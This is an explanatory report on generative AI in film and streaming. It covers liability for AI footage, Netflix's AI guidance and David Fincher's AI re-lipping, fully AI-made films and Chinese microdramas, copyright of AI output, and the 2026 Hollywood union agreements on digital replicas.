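Next, the producer turns to the effects company, which had promised to deliver original work. That promise may be worth very little if the effects company is small and has no insurance of its own. The last company left is the AI company, but it made its promise to the effects company, which held the account. The producer and the streaming service have no contract with the AI company, so they probably cannot claim from it directly. The effects company has to make the claim, and indemnities usually require the customer to report a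 lawsuit quickly and let the AI company run the defence.

That last condition can cause a conflict, because the producer wants to settle and get the series back online, while the AI company may want to fight to avoid a precedent about its model.

How much the AI company pays depends on what the artist did. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the AI company's indemnity, if it applies, covers up to $1 million and reaches the producer through the effects company, which has no money of its own.

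| What happened | AI company | Insurer | Producer | Streaming service |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The artist typed a general description, and the indemnity applies | $1,000,000 | $475,000 | $125,000 | $0 |
| The artist uploaded a still of the character, and the indemnity excludes uploads | $0 | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $0 |
| The artist uploaded a still, and the policy excludes generative AI | $0 | $0 | $1,600,000 | $0 |
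| As in the row above, but the producer has only $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 | $1,400,000 |

The last row is realistic because producers often set up a separate company for each film or series, and that company may have little money left after delivery. The streaming service stays liable to the studio whatever its contract with the producer says. It can reduce this risk by requiring insurance that expressly covers AI footage, or by withholding part of the producer's fee. It can also set rules for how producers use AI, as Netflix has done.

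A licensed model would not change the second row. The studio's complaint is about the shot, and the artist supplied the character, so the claim would stand even if the developer had paid for all its training data. A licence from the studio that owns the character would have prevented the claim, but no producer would pay anything like $40 million for eight seconds of a villain that was meant to be original.

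## How Netflix uses AI in production

Netflix commissions and streams films and series, and has owned a company that makes AI tools for film-makers since March 2026. On some productions it can therefore be the distributor, the customer and the AI developer at once. Its executives have also discussed the use of AI in specific finished shots, mostly with investors, who have an interest in savings.

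### The collapsing building in *El Eternauta*

*El Eternauta* (2025) is an Argentine science-fiction series about survivors of a deadly snowfall in Buenos Aires. In July 2025, Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that the production team had worked with Netflix's effects specialists to create a sequence of a building collapsing with generative AI. He said it was the first finished AI-generated footage in a Netflix original. According to Sarandos, the work was completed ten times faster than it would have been with conventional effects, which would have exceeded the series' budget.

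The speech surprised analysts, according to StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production*. Two years earlier, Hollywood's writers and actors had gone on strike partly over AI.

Sarandos did not say how many days the sequence took, how many artists worked on it, which model they used or what its developer had trained it on. The tenfold figure is a comparison with an estimate, because nobody made the same sequence the old way. Even if it is accurate, it covers only one sequence. If, for example, AI cut work on the collapse from 20 weeks to two while other artists spent 30 weeks on the rest of the effects, the series would be ready no sooner.

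The claim about cost is easier to believe, but it doesn't mean that AI saved money. If the production could never have afforded to create the collapse with conventional effects, the writers would have cut it or kept it off screen, and the production would have spent nothing on it. Using AI therefore probably made the series slightly more expensive, though it gave the audience a better scene.

In April 2025, Sarandos said the whole of *Pedro Páramo* (2024) cost about as much as the effects alone on *The Irishman* (2019). *The Irishman* used effects to make its stars look decades younger. Its cinematographer, Rodrigo Prieto, later directed *Pedro Páramo* for Netflix in Mexico and used AI tools for the same purpose. The comparison doesn't show how much AI saved, because *The Irishman* runs for three and a half hours and shows its stars at younger ages for much of that time. Calculating the savings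 would require a price for the same shots done both ways.

### What producers have to ask permission for

Netflix published guidance on generative AI for its production partners in August 2025, a month after Sarandos described the collapsing building. Producers have to tell Netflix about any use they intend to make of AI. They then check the plan against five conditions, which TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* lists:

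1. The output does not copy identifiable features of material the production does not own, or infringe copyright.
2. The tool does not store, reuse or train on the production's material.
3. Where possible, the tool runs in a secure business environment.
4. The generated material is temporary and does not appear in the finished work.
5. AI does not replace performances or union-covered work, or generate new performances, without consent.

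If a plan meets all five conditions, telling Netflix may be enough. A producer who answers "no" or "unsure" to any of them has to ask a Netflix contact and may need written approval, according to the guidance quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Some uses always need written approval. The table combines the five conditions with the examples in ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use*.

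| Planned use | What Netflix requires |
|---|---|
| Generating ideas, such as mood boards | Usually only notice |
| A temporary shot that editors will replace | Usually only notice, if the plan meets the other conditions |
| Any generated material in the finished film | Written approval in advance |
| Changing a character or a performance | Written approval in advance; the performer's consent if AI replaces or creates a performance |
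| A use that materially affects union work | Written approval in advance |
| Letting a model train on material made for Netflix | Not allowed |
| Invented footage that viewers could mistake for real events | Producers should avoid it |

The fourth condition has the widest effect. Every shot like the collapse in *El Eternauta* fails it, so in practice it triggers a review. Netflix evidently wants such shots and wants to know about them before they reach subscribers.

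The rules on performances are strict even for small changes. A subtle change to an actor's delivery, tone or intent may cause legal or reputational trouble, according to the European film site Cineuropa. That warning is directly relevant to David Fincher's latest film, whose editors combined the sound of actors in one take with their faces from another.

### InterPositive and a production's own footage

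Netflix bought InterPositive, an AI company founded by the actor and director Ben Affleck, in March 2026. Bloomberg reported that month that the price could reach $600 million and that the director David Fincher was using InterPositive's tools (cited in Landymore, 2026, *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI*).

InterPositive starts from footage the crew has already shot, while most of the video models described earlier start from a prompt. When Netflix announced the purchase, Affleck explained that the software builds a model from a production's daily footage. Editors and effects artists can then use that model to relight a shot, replace a background or fill in a shot the crew missed.

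This would suit a director who films dozens of takes, because the model gets many views of the same actor in the same costume and light. It also reduces one legal risk, because a model that has learned a room from the production's own footage is less likely to fill it with someone else's designs.

One film's footage is very little data for training a model. Even Lionsgate's whole catalogue was reportedly too small for its custom model. InterPositive's task is narrower, though, and Affleck's team also filmed its own training material on a soundstage. If the software also relies on a larger general model, questions about that model's training data remain.

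InterPositive also seems to conflict with Netflix's second condition, because it works by learning from a production's material. The condition makes more sense as a rule about outside companies. A producer who uploads unreleased scenes to a public video service could lose control of them, while footage that goes into InterPositive stays with Netflix.

Whether $600 million was a good price depends on savings that nobody outside Netflix can measure. Netflix planned to spend about $18 billion on films and series in 2025. If the tools cut that by 1 percent, they would save $180 million a year and repay their price in a little over three years. That would require a cut of more than 1 percent in the spending they can affect, because much of the $18 billion goes on licences, salaries and sets that post-production software cannot make cheaper.

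### What Fincher says AI did in *Cliff Booth*

*The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, which Fincher directed from a script by Quentin Tarantino, opened in IMAX cinemas in November 2026 and reaches Netflix on 23 December. Fincher explained the use of AI in a 25 November episode of The Ringer's podcast *The Big Picture*. *David Fincher Is All In On A.I. In Filmmaking* (Franklin, 2026) quotes the main passages.

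When an actor looked best in one take and sounded best in another, Fincher's editors combined the better picture with the better sound, even if the lips did not match. They then tried to hide the mismatch, for example by cutting to the other person in the conversation. Where that did not work, they could use AI to "re-lip" the shot, changing the actor's mouth to fit the words.

The usual solution is automated dialogue replacement, or ADR, also called looping. The actor returns months later, watches the scene in a studio and says the lines again in time with the picture. The new recording often lacks the energy of the original scene. Fincher said ADR made up "maybe five percent" of this film and took four or five days.

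That figure does not measure how much of the film AI changed. Фильм Про's *Финчер раскрыл, как именно использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме* (2026), a Russian summary of Variety's report on the interview, says that AI handled the rest of the synchronisation. Fincher's quoted words are more cautious, describing AI as something the editors could use "if we have to". Sound and picture from the same take already match, so they would not need AI synchronisation. With a low share of ADR, the film could contain a few dozen altered mouths or hundreds.

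### What viewers thought they saw

The complaints began on 19 November, after early screenings. Patrick Tomasso, a film-maker and critic who often discusses the technical side of film on YouTube, said the film had some of the "most blatant and egregious AI use" in any studio film. He listed faces that change during a scene, odd physics, garbled fine lines, AI-made signs, fire and traffic, and actors whose whole bodies seemed to come from another performance. Another user, who claimed to work in visual effects, called the amount of AI "astounding". Landymore describes a shot in the trailer in which two people on a wagon hold the reins while facing away from the horses.

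AlloCiné's *Même David Fincher s'y met* (2026) reports that Fincher had described altered lips, while some viewers believed that AI had generated entire scenes.

Part of the difference comes from timing. According to The A.V. Club's *David Fincher says AI is great for fixing all the imperfect humans* (2026), Fincher recorded the podcast before critics had seen the film, so he was not replying to them, and neither he nor Netflix had commented on the accusations by 25 November. Three days later, The Playlist's *David Fincher Says A.I. Isn’t “Hurting Cinema* (2026) reported that Fincher defended the AI work, described digital alterations and denied that AI was harming cinema. *David Fincher Considers Ending Career After Setting His Reputation on Fire* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I'm fixing things you may never be aware of."

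Some of what viewers noticed fits Fincher's first account. Software that redraws a mouth can also distort the cheeks and jaw, which would make a face seem to change mid-scene. The apparent body swaps could come from an older effects technique, since editors were combining parts of different takes in one frame long before generative AI.

But altering lips would not produce false street signs, fire or traffic. If viewers are right about even a few of those, AI did more in this film than Fincher described on the podcast. It probably did, because tools such as InterPositive's can replace backgrounds, and Fincher's later comments were about more than mouths. He had also used generative AI before, to tidy the composition of shots in the 4K restoration of *Se7en*.

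The number of shots involved is much harder to establish, because viewers are judging by eye and ordinary digital effects can also produce bad fire or strange movement. The wagon may be a mistake in staging or editing. Suspicion has also become common, and the Netflix films *Ink*, *Animals* and *14th* faced similar accusations before this one, according to The A.V. Club's *David Fincher's openness to AI isn't helping the Cliff Booth AI accusations* (2026). A list of altered shots from the effects department would settle most of the argument. Without one, viewers will at least be able to pause the streaming release to check individual shots.

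Fincher accepted that a few shots were not perfect yet and expected to fix them, according to Фильм Про. A faulty shot is easier to replace in a streaming file than in hundreds of cinemas, but any fixes will come after critics have written their reviews.

### From planning to the final cut

AI speeds up planning more clearly than any later stage. Netflix told shareholders in October 2025 that the producers of the Spanish series *Billionaires' Bunker* had used generative tools to explore costumes and sets before filming. A designer can look at dozens of bunker designs in an afternoon and reject nearly all of them, but somebody still has to choose one, draw it properly and build it. Planning images can also lead to copying on screen, even if the images themselves are never shown, because a costume department might reproduce a generated jacket that turns out to be another film's design.

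The largest changes to work on set are still only ideas. Fincher told the podcast that he imagines filming the main view of a scene 20 or 25 times with a full crew on a real set, then using AI to correct the focus or move a hair away from an actor's eye. Welch (2026), in *David Fincher Details His Vision for AI Filmmaking*, quotes a lower number, with actors repeating their movements only 15 times.

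If a crew needs four hours to light a scene and five minutes for each take, cutting 50 takes to 25 shortens the work from 490 minutes to 365, or by about a quarter. The production would save more time by not filming close-ups, since each one usually needs new lighting and a new camera position. Фильм Про reports that Fincher also wants AI to create close-ups from wider shots. AI would then be generating details of an actor's face that no camera recorded up close, so Netflix's rule on performances would almost certainly apply.

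AI can replace whole tasks in effects work. An artist who wants a building to fall normally models it, breaks it into pieces, simulates the fall, adds dust and lights the result. A video model can produce all of that in one generation if the exact position of each brick doesn't matter. If the director wants the bricks to land differently, the artist has to generate the shot again or repair it by hand. Making actors look younger is a more controlled process. Netflix told shareholders that the opening flashback of *Happy Gilmore 2* (2025) combined generative AI with a system that records actors in three dimensions. The actors still had to perform, and the crew had to run an additional recording system.

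Dubbing may become more laborious, at least when producers want it to look right. A conventional dub replaces the voices and leaves the picture unchanged. For the 2025 American cinema release of the Swedish science-fiction film *Watch the Skies*, which is not a Netflix production, the actors recorded their lines again in English, and software from the company Flawless changed their mouths to match. This is Fincher's re-lipping applied to a whole film. If a film has 60 minutes of visible speech and the distributor wants ten languages, somebody has to check 600 minutes of altered faces. The result could attract viewers who dislike dubbed films. The software removes only the step of fitting each translated line to the original lip movements. Synthetic voices could also remove the recording sessions, but voice actors would lose that work.

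Fincher's account is most useful on editing, because it describes work on a finished film. AI replaced some ADR sessions, which cost money and depend on actors' schedules. It also gave the editors far more to choose from, and Fincher called the process "freeing" and compared the film to plasticine. With 25 takes of a line, an editor normally has 25 versions, each with its own sound and picture. If the sound from any take can go with the picture from any other, there are 25 × 25 = 625. Nobody will try them all, and a good editor will reject most of them at once, but a perfectionist could easily spend the time saved on ADR looking for a slightly better combination, and so finish no sooner.

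### The risks that stay with the producer

Netflix's guidance can reduce the company's legal and reputational risk, the copyright litigator Mark Lezama said in Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix’s AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review*, but only if producers follow it, which leaves much of the checking to them.

The first of the five conditions, that the output does not copy protected material, is the hardest for a producer to confirm honestly. It is as hard to check here as it is when clearing a film for insurance. For almost any general video model, the truthful answer is "unsure", and a producer who gives it may have to wait for approval during a tight schedule. If the producer answers "yes" and is wrong, Netflix has written evidence that the mistake was the producer's.

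The same standards apply to outside suppliers, possibly including post-production subcontractors, according to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*. A producer may need to know, for example, which model a freelancer in another country used to remove a lamp post from a shot. Few producers have had to ask such questions before, and the effects company may not know the answer.

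Netflix's approval allows a producer to use the tool but does not by itself cancel the producer's usual indemnity. A careful producer will ask Netflix to state in the approval who pays if there is a claim, and will show the approval to the insurer before delivery.

The producer has a much better case for asking Netflix to pay when the tool is InterPositive, because Netflix owns the software and can find out what went into it, while the producer has to rely on what Netflix says. The case is weaker if the artist's own prompt or reference pictures caused the problem.

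Getting consent from actors is more awkward, because the need for it may arise late. An editor might discover months after filming that a scene works best with the face from take 12 and the voice from take 31. If the actor's contract allows the change, the editor can make it once Netflix approves. Otherwise, the producer has to ask the actor, who may reasonably want to see the scene first or be paid for it. An actor who refuses can still re-record the line in a studio.

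## AI-made films and series on streaming services

Netflix has used AI mostly in productions filmed with actors. Other companies have released films and series in which AI generated every image, and Chinese phone apps carry tens of thousands of such series. Whether these films and series make sense as a business depends on how many people will watch them and whether anyone can own the images.

### What had reached viewers by December 2026

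| Title | What AI generated | Status on 5 December 2026 | Known figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese short dramas | Most or all of the pictures | Released on phone apps | More than 114,000 in the first quarter of 2026; as little as $3,000 each |
| *House of David*, season 2 | More than 350 shots | Released on Amazon's Prime Video | About 44 AI shots an episode |
| *Sanxingdui* | The whole film | In Chinese cinemas since 23 October | Cost $1.5 million; took about $180,000 in four days |
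| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | Every image | One-week run in Los Angeles; wide release planned for 22 January 2027 | About 31 people, one year |
| *Be Brave* | Some sequences of a documentary | Premiered at the Venice festival on 10 September | None |
| *Hell Grind* | The whole film | Market screening in Cannes on 21 May | None |
| An AI version of *The Odyssey* | Not yet known | Announced in July | None |

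JoBlo's *The explosive trailer for Hell Grind presents the first sci-fi heist film* describes a Cannes screening for the market, where distributors look for films to buy, not a festival premiere. The AI *Odyssey* had only been announced when Euronews asked in *AI-Parasit* (2026) who would pay for it, shortly before Christopher Nolan's film of the same story opened.

### Amazon's series, dubs and recaps

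*House of David* is a biblical drama with a human cast. Its first season, in 2025, had 73 AI-generated shots, some of them in a fantasy sequence about Goliath's origins. The second season had more than 350, or about 7 percent of the total if each of its eight episodes contained 600 shots. Amazon reported 22 million viewers in the first season's first 17 days, but that season was almost entirely filmed, so the figure is weak evidence of demand for AI-made television.

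Amazon's film and television studio set up a team called AI Studio in August 2025. The team builds tools for tasks such as keeping a character consistent between shots, and planned to let outside film-makers test them from March 2026. *Prime Video exec sets out vision for AI in the creative industries* (Priestley, 2026) reports that Kelly Day, Prime Video's head of international, told a London conference in September that AI was the industry's next shift and "the biggest yet". A month later, *Amazon Has TV’s First Fully AI-Made Series. There’s No Going Back* (Barmack, 2026) credited Prime Video with the first television series made entirely with AI. That can only be true of conventional television, because Chinese apps had already released thousands of AI-made series.

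Amazon had already faced complaints about AI additions to existing shows. In late 2025 it put AI-generated English dubs on several anime titles, including *Banana Fish*, and labelled them as a test. Viewers mocked the flat voices, voice actors objected, and Amazon removed the English dubs within days. *Banana Fish* had never had an English dub, but fans who had waited years for a proper one were unlikely to see an artificial dub as better than none.

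In December 2025, Amazon also withdrew its AI-made video recaps after the one for *Fallout* got the plot wrong. Its narration dated scenes set in 2077 to the 1950s. Anyone who had seen the series could have caught the mistake, so Amazon evidently published the recap without checking it carefully. Such a recap saves a few hours of an editor's time, a small benefit compared with the embarrassment of the error.

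### Short dramas in China

Microdramas are series made for phones, usually with dozens of episodes of a minute or two each. Chinese companies released more than 120,000 of them in the first quarter of 2026, and more than 95 percent were AI-generated, compared with almost none a year earlier, according to Caixin figures cited in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026). That is at least 114,000 AI-generated titles, or nearly 1,300 a day.

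Those figures count releases and don't measure viewing. With 1,300 released a day, most titles probably have very few viewers, and a handful may account for most of the viewing. Producers can accept that because each title is cheap to make. At the lowest reported cost of $3,000 each, a company could make 500 microdramas for the $1.5 million that *Sanxingdui* cost, and it would have five hits if one in a hundred succeeded.

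The short-episode format also suits AI-generated video. A small screen hides faults in hands and lettering, and an episode ends before an unstable face becomes too distracting. Viewers can usually sample a series before paying, which takes about a minute. A feature film lacks these advantages because audiences buy tickets first, then watch it on a large screen for an hour and a half. Chinese actors have lost work to AI-made dramas, but it is harder to tell whether viewers prefer these dramas, because watching one is weak evidence of preference when nearly every new title is AI-made.

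### Two films in cinemas

*Sanxingdui*, whose subtitle is translated in English-language reports as either *Future Memories* or *Future Past*, is about an archaeologist who has to save a future world enslaved by AI. Nearly 100 people took more than two years to make it, according to AFP's *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (2026). The budget works out to about $15,000 per person, so presumably either most of them worked on the film for only part of that time or the producer, Bona Film Group, paid some of them from another budget.

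Cinemas gave the film a real chance, scheduling 10,000 screenings on its opening day, according to gen-ai.news' *China's First Fully AI-Generated Film is Crashing and Burning* (2026). The film took about $180,000 from Friday to Monday. Even if all that money had come from the first day's screenings, they would have averaged $18 each, or about three tickets at 40 yuan. Chinese cinemas keep more than half of the ticket money, so the film's backers would have received less than $90,000 from these sales. Bona and any partners therefore bore nearly all of the loss.

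Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese film at the University of Southern California, told Ganglani that the public is "highly skeptical" of AI in major features but accepts it in short ones. He thinks AI features may do better on streaming services. He may be right, but the failure of one film, *Sanxingdui*, is weak evidence, because plenty of conventionally made science fiction fails too. Low cost alone does not explain the failure. *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster* (Loynds, 2026) contrasts *Sanxingdui* with an animated film that cost $200 and became a hit in China.

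The film *Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened in Los Angeles on 4 December. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) reports that generative AI created every image in the film. Its director, Zack London, makes AI science-fiction shorts under the name Gossip Goblin and has an Instagram audience of 1.5 million. Fable Studios, an AI startup that Amazon has invested in, produced the film.

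London told interviewers that about 31 people worked on the film and that the team put in 60-hour weeks for a year, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). That is a small crew by Hollywood standards, but if all 31 had worked those hours every week, the total would be about 97,000 hours. Human actors supplied the voices, and people also made the music.

The first reviews were mixed, according to *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (Camp, 2026). The January release will be more informative than the Los Angeles run, because some large chains have agreed to show the film and it will have to attract paying audiences who have never heard of London.

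### What 36 million views of a trailer can show

In November 2026, an AI-made trailer called *Nuremberg 1561* drew a reported 36 million views on X in about three weeks. The title presumably refers to the morning in 1561 when people in Nuremberg reported strange objects fighting in the sky. The view count doesn't show which models the trailer's maker used, how many people worked on it or how many clips they threw away, all of which matter for judging whether the same methods could produce a feature.

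To make another short film, *Catacombs*, Kévin Mendiboure worked alone and used 3,229 generations over 242 hours, according to *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026). That is about six 40-hour weeks, at an average of one generation every four and a half minutes. Making a trailer look good is easier still, because an editor can use two seconds of a clip and cut before anything goes wrong. A trailer also doesn't need long conversations or scenes in which a character crosses a room, sits down and changes their mind.

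The 36 million figure is also not a count of people, because X raises a post's public count when the post appears on a logged-in user's screen and can count the same person more than once. X counts video views separately, after two seconds of play. Neither count measures how many people watched to the end.

If the 36 million views came from 12 million people and 1% of them later bought a $12 ticket, a feature would gross $1.44 million, of which cinemas would keep about half. At 0.1%, it would gross $144,000, less than *Sanxingdui*. The result depends almost entirely on the share of viewers who would buy a ticket, which the view count doesn't measure.

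The final trailer for *Avengers: Doomsday* had 563 million views by 25 November, according to Euronews' *Avengers* (2026), almost 16 times as many. The two counts probably cover different platforms and periods, so the ratio is rough. More importantly, Marvel can use ticket sales from earlier *Avengers* films to estimate how trailer views turn into sales, while nobody has such a record for AI-made features.

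Trailers can draw many views even when they are misleading or advertise a film that does not exist. In December 2025 YouTube closed two channels, Screen Culture and KH Studio, that had used AI to make such trailers. Together the channels had more than a billion views. People were curious about a new film with a favourite actor, and the trailers were free to watch.

Still, the trailer's 36 million views suggest that the pictures and the idea can stop people scrolling, which an unknown film-maker would otherwise have to pay for. An investor should want to know how many viewers finished the trailer, signed up for news of a film and, ideally, would pay for a first episode. London's shorts have more than a billion views, according to his producer, so ticket sales in January will provide the first useful comparison between views and sales in the United States.

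Creators who want to make a living from free videos also depend on YouTube's payment rules. Since July 2025, YouTube has called mass-produced and repetitive videos "inauthentic content" and refused to share advertising revenue with channels that rely on them. The rule does not ban AI, so a creator who writes and edits an original AI-made series can still earn money, but one who publishes hundreds of near-identical stories from a template risks losing the whole channel's income. YouTube decides the cases in between, so those creators can't be sure they will be paid.

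### Can anyone own the pictures?

A streaming service pays for a series partly because competitors can't show it. That exclusivity depends on copyright, and US copyright protects only what a human created.

The clearest court decision on AI authorship is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and named his AI system as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025 that an author has to be human. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Because Thaler had given up the argument that he was the author himself, the ruling doesn't settle whether a film-maker who spends months directing an AI model can claim authorship.

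The Copyright Office addressed that position in a January 2025 report on whether AI output can be copyrighted. It concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give the user enough control over the result to be its author. A prompt describes an idea, and the model fills in the expression, such as the shape of a face or the fall of the light. Trying many times doesn't change this, so on the Office's view Mendiboure's 3,229 attempts would not by themselves make him the author of any one shot.

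The US Copyright Office recognises three kinds of human contribution to AI-generated work. An artist's own drawing remains protected where it is still visible in the output. An artist can also protect creative changes made to a generated picture afterwards. A film-maker can own a creative selection and arrangement of generated material, even if each piece is free to copy. In 2023 the Office applied this reasoning to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures made in Midjourney, and registered the text and the arrangement but not the individual pictures. In 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture whose maker had selected and combined many generated parts.

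Artists who disagree with the US Copyright Office compare the model to a camera. A photographer presses a button and chemistry or electronics makes the picture, yet US courts have protected photographs since the 1880s. Jason Allen, who used at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning image, has gone to court in Colorado to challenge the Office's refusal to register it. Photographers also take hundreds of frames and keep one, which strengthens the comparison. But a photographer can usually predict what the camera will record, while someone who types "a sad king in a ruined hall" doesn't know which king will appear. That difference will shrink as models follow instructions and reference inputs more closely, and the Office said it might revisit its conclusion if the technology changed.

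Chinese courts have been more willing than US courts to treat the user as the author. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture of a young woman that a user had made with Stable Diffusion, because the user had chosen and revised the prompts and settings. It awarded 500 yuan, about $75. Later decisions were stricter. A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect generated pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs in 2025, and the Beijing court has rejected a claimant who could not document how a picture was made. A Chinese producer therefore has a reasonable chance of owning AI-made pictures in China if it keeps its prompts and drafts. The same pictures would probably get less protection in a US court, so competitors could be free to copy parts of a microdrama in the US that are protected in China.

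### What a rival could copy from one film

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* makes a good example, because its producer describes the narrative as human-made and AI made the images. Suppose the film-makers wrote all the dialogue themselves, generated most shots from text, and based some on their own drawings. Under the Copyright Office's approach, a US court would probably treat the parts like this:

| Part of the film | Protected? | What a rival could do |
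|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and detailed plot | Yes | Use the general idea, such as a man fighting a mollusc, but not the lines or the developed story |
| Actors' recorded voices and the music | Yes | Hire other actors and write new music |
| A shot generated from text alone | Probably not | Copy the silent shot into another video |
| A shot based on the film-makers' drawing | Yes, as far as the drawing is still visible | Copy only what the model added |
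| A shot that an artist repainted | The artist's changes | Use the unaltered version, if it is available |
| The choice and order of shots | Yes, if creative | Use a few shots in a different order |
| The title | No | Use it, unless trademark law prevents that |

Uploading the complete film without permission is the most common kind of theft, and it infringes copyright because the upload includes the dialogue, music and editing. An advertiser who takes five silent seconds of a generated landscape probably doesn't infringe any rights. Taking the few seconds in which the musician Grimes appears in person would be riskier because of her right of publicity.

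A villain who becomes popular is a harder case. If a model invented the villain's face and armour from a short prompt, a rival could put much the same figure on a T-shirt. The film-makers would still own the villain's lines and, to some extent, a personality developed in the script, but merchandise depends mostly on appearance. A studio that hopes for a franchise should have an artist draw its main characters before generating them. The drawings cost little and give the studio character designs it can own.

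A rival usually can't tell which shots are free to copy, since a shot that looks generated may closely follow somebody's drawing. That uncertainty protects the owner in practice, at least until a lawsuit. Before suing over a US film, the owner normally has to apply to register the copyright and disclose any substantial AI-generated material. The production records that an insurer wants would also help show which parts a human made.

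In a sales contract, a producer normally promises a streaming service that it owns the whole film and can grant exclusive rights. For a film with AI-made pictures, that promise may be partly untrue, and the service could demand its money back if a competitor lawfully used some of the shots. The contract should instead list what the producer owns and state who takes the risk for the rest. This is much less of a problem for *House of David*, because actors, writers and camera crews made nearly all of what a rival would want.

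### What audiences say and what the labels tell them

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 76 percent of American adults said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text were made by people or AI. More than half had little or no confidence that they could. *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* (Cheng, 2026) reports that younger viewers have shown "heavy resistance to even the idea" of AI-made films and shows.

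People's opinions about AI in general poorly predict what they will watch. Many who dislike the idea of an AI-made series may still enjoy one that a friend recommends, or not realise that AI made it. A better test would show two groups the same film and tell only one that AI had made it. Without such a test, it is difficult to tell whether viewers dislike the images or the AI label.

Film-makers have reason to worry about the AI label. Inquisitr reports that London doesn't want to hide his use of AI but told The Hollywood Reporter that mentioning it "sucks all the air out of the room". His producer, Edward Saatchi, is presenting the film to cinemas as animation, partly to make them comfortable with it. But the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences ruled in November that the film could not compete for the animated feature Oscar, because the Academy's rules define animation as a human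 craft.

AI labels on streaming services vary by title. Amazon marked its anime dubs as an AI test in the audio menu. The British Board of Film Classification lists a two-minute Amazon trailer from December 2025 as *Sayen (AI Lip Sync)*, so viewers can see from the title that software changed the actors' mouths. A specific label like this is more useful than a general "made with AI" notice, which could mean anything from a cleaned-up background to an invented cast. YouTube asks creators to disclose realistic altered or generated scenes, and China has required visible labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

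Documentaries need the most precise labels, because viewers treat the footage as evidence. *Be Brave*, about the fashion entrepreneur Renzo Rosso, mixes real interviews and archive footage with AI video that viewers will probably struggle to recognise, according to Reuters' *AI-powered documentary tests cinema’s boundaries in Venice* (2026). A disclosure only in the closing credits would leave the audience guessing for the whole film. A small mark on each generated sequence would solve that but spoil some of the effect the director wanted.

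## The 2026 agreements of the actors' and writers' unions

Hollywood's unions bargain every few years with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios and streaming services. The contracts set minimum pay and working conditions for everyone a signatory company hires under them. They also give performers some protection where the law gives none, for example by letting a union object when a studio casts an AI-generated character that resembles no real person.

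The contracts of the Writers Guild of America (WGA), SAG-AFTRA and the Directors Guild of America (DGA) expired in May or June 2026. Each union reached a new agreement without a strike.

### What the 2023 strikes won

In 2023, writers worried that studios would use AI for first drafts and hire writers only to revise them. Revision pays much less than original work, as *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains. The contract that ended the writers' strike therefore did not count AI output as literary or source material. A writer who receives an AI-generated outline gets the same credit and pay as one who started without an outline. The company must disclose that the outline came from AI and cannot require writers to use AI software.

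The writers' 2023 contract did not settle the dispute over AI training. According to Fortune (2023), studios could still train AI on scripts they owned, and writers kept the right to argue that this exploited their work. The two sides agreed to meet at least twice a year.

In a 118-day strike, actors won a requirement that studios obtain informed consent and pay fairly for digital replicas (Swezey, *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters*, 2026). Producers also had to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer.

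### The new contracts and the votes

The writers' contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. Members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456, with 90.38 percent in favor, according to Screen Daily. More than 11,000 members were eligible to vote, so turnout was at most 43 percent. About 9,000 voted on the 2023 contract.

SAG-AFTRA began talks on 9 February, paused them on 15 March and reached a deal on 2 May, five days after they resumed, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that 91.42 percent of voters approved it in the ballot that closed on 4 June, but only 19.25 percent of members voted. About 18 percent of eligible members therefore voted yes and less than 2 percent voted no. Because turnout was so low, the result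 is weak evidence of what actors in general think of the AI terms.

Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The studios wanted the longer term for stability, and SAG-AFTRA accepted it only after the studios "made it worthwhile to members", according to the union's magazine article *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026).

The agreements covered more than AI. The WGA says its health fund was a key focus of the talks and expects the deal to add at least $321 million to the fund over four years. SAG-AFTRA won a merger of two pension plans.

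### What changed for digital replicas

The table compares the old and new rules for actors. It draws on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Situation | Under the 2023 contract | Under the 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| A producer builds a replica from ordinary footage, without a scan | Wording left room for dispute | Same protections as for a scanned replica |
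| A producer uses a replica that it did not make itself | Consent required; pay open to negotiation | Consent required; at least the day performer's rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them |
| A replica performs a foreign-language dub | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts on or after 1 July 2027 |
| A producer alters a scene digitally after filming | No consent needed if the change fits how the scene was "scripted, performed and/or recorded" | Same, but only a script that the actor had received by the last day of filming the scene counts |
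| A producer wants to use a replica during a strike | No specific ban | Banned if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| A producer sells a replica | No specific rule | The seller stays responsible unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the contract's rules in writing |

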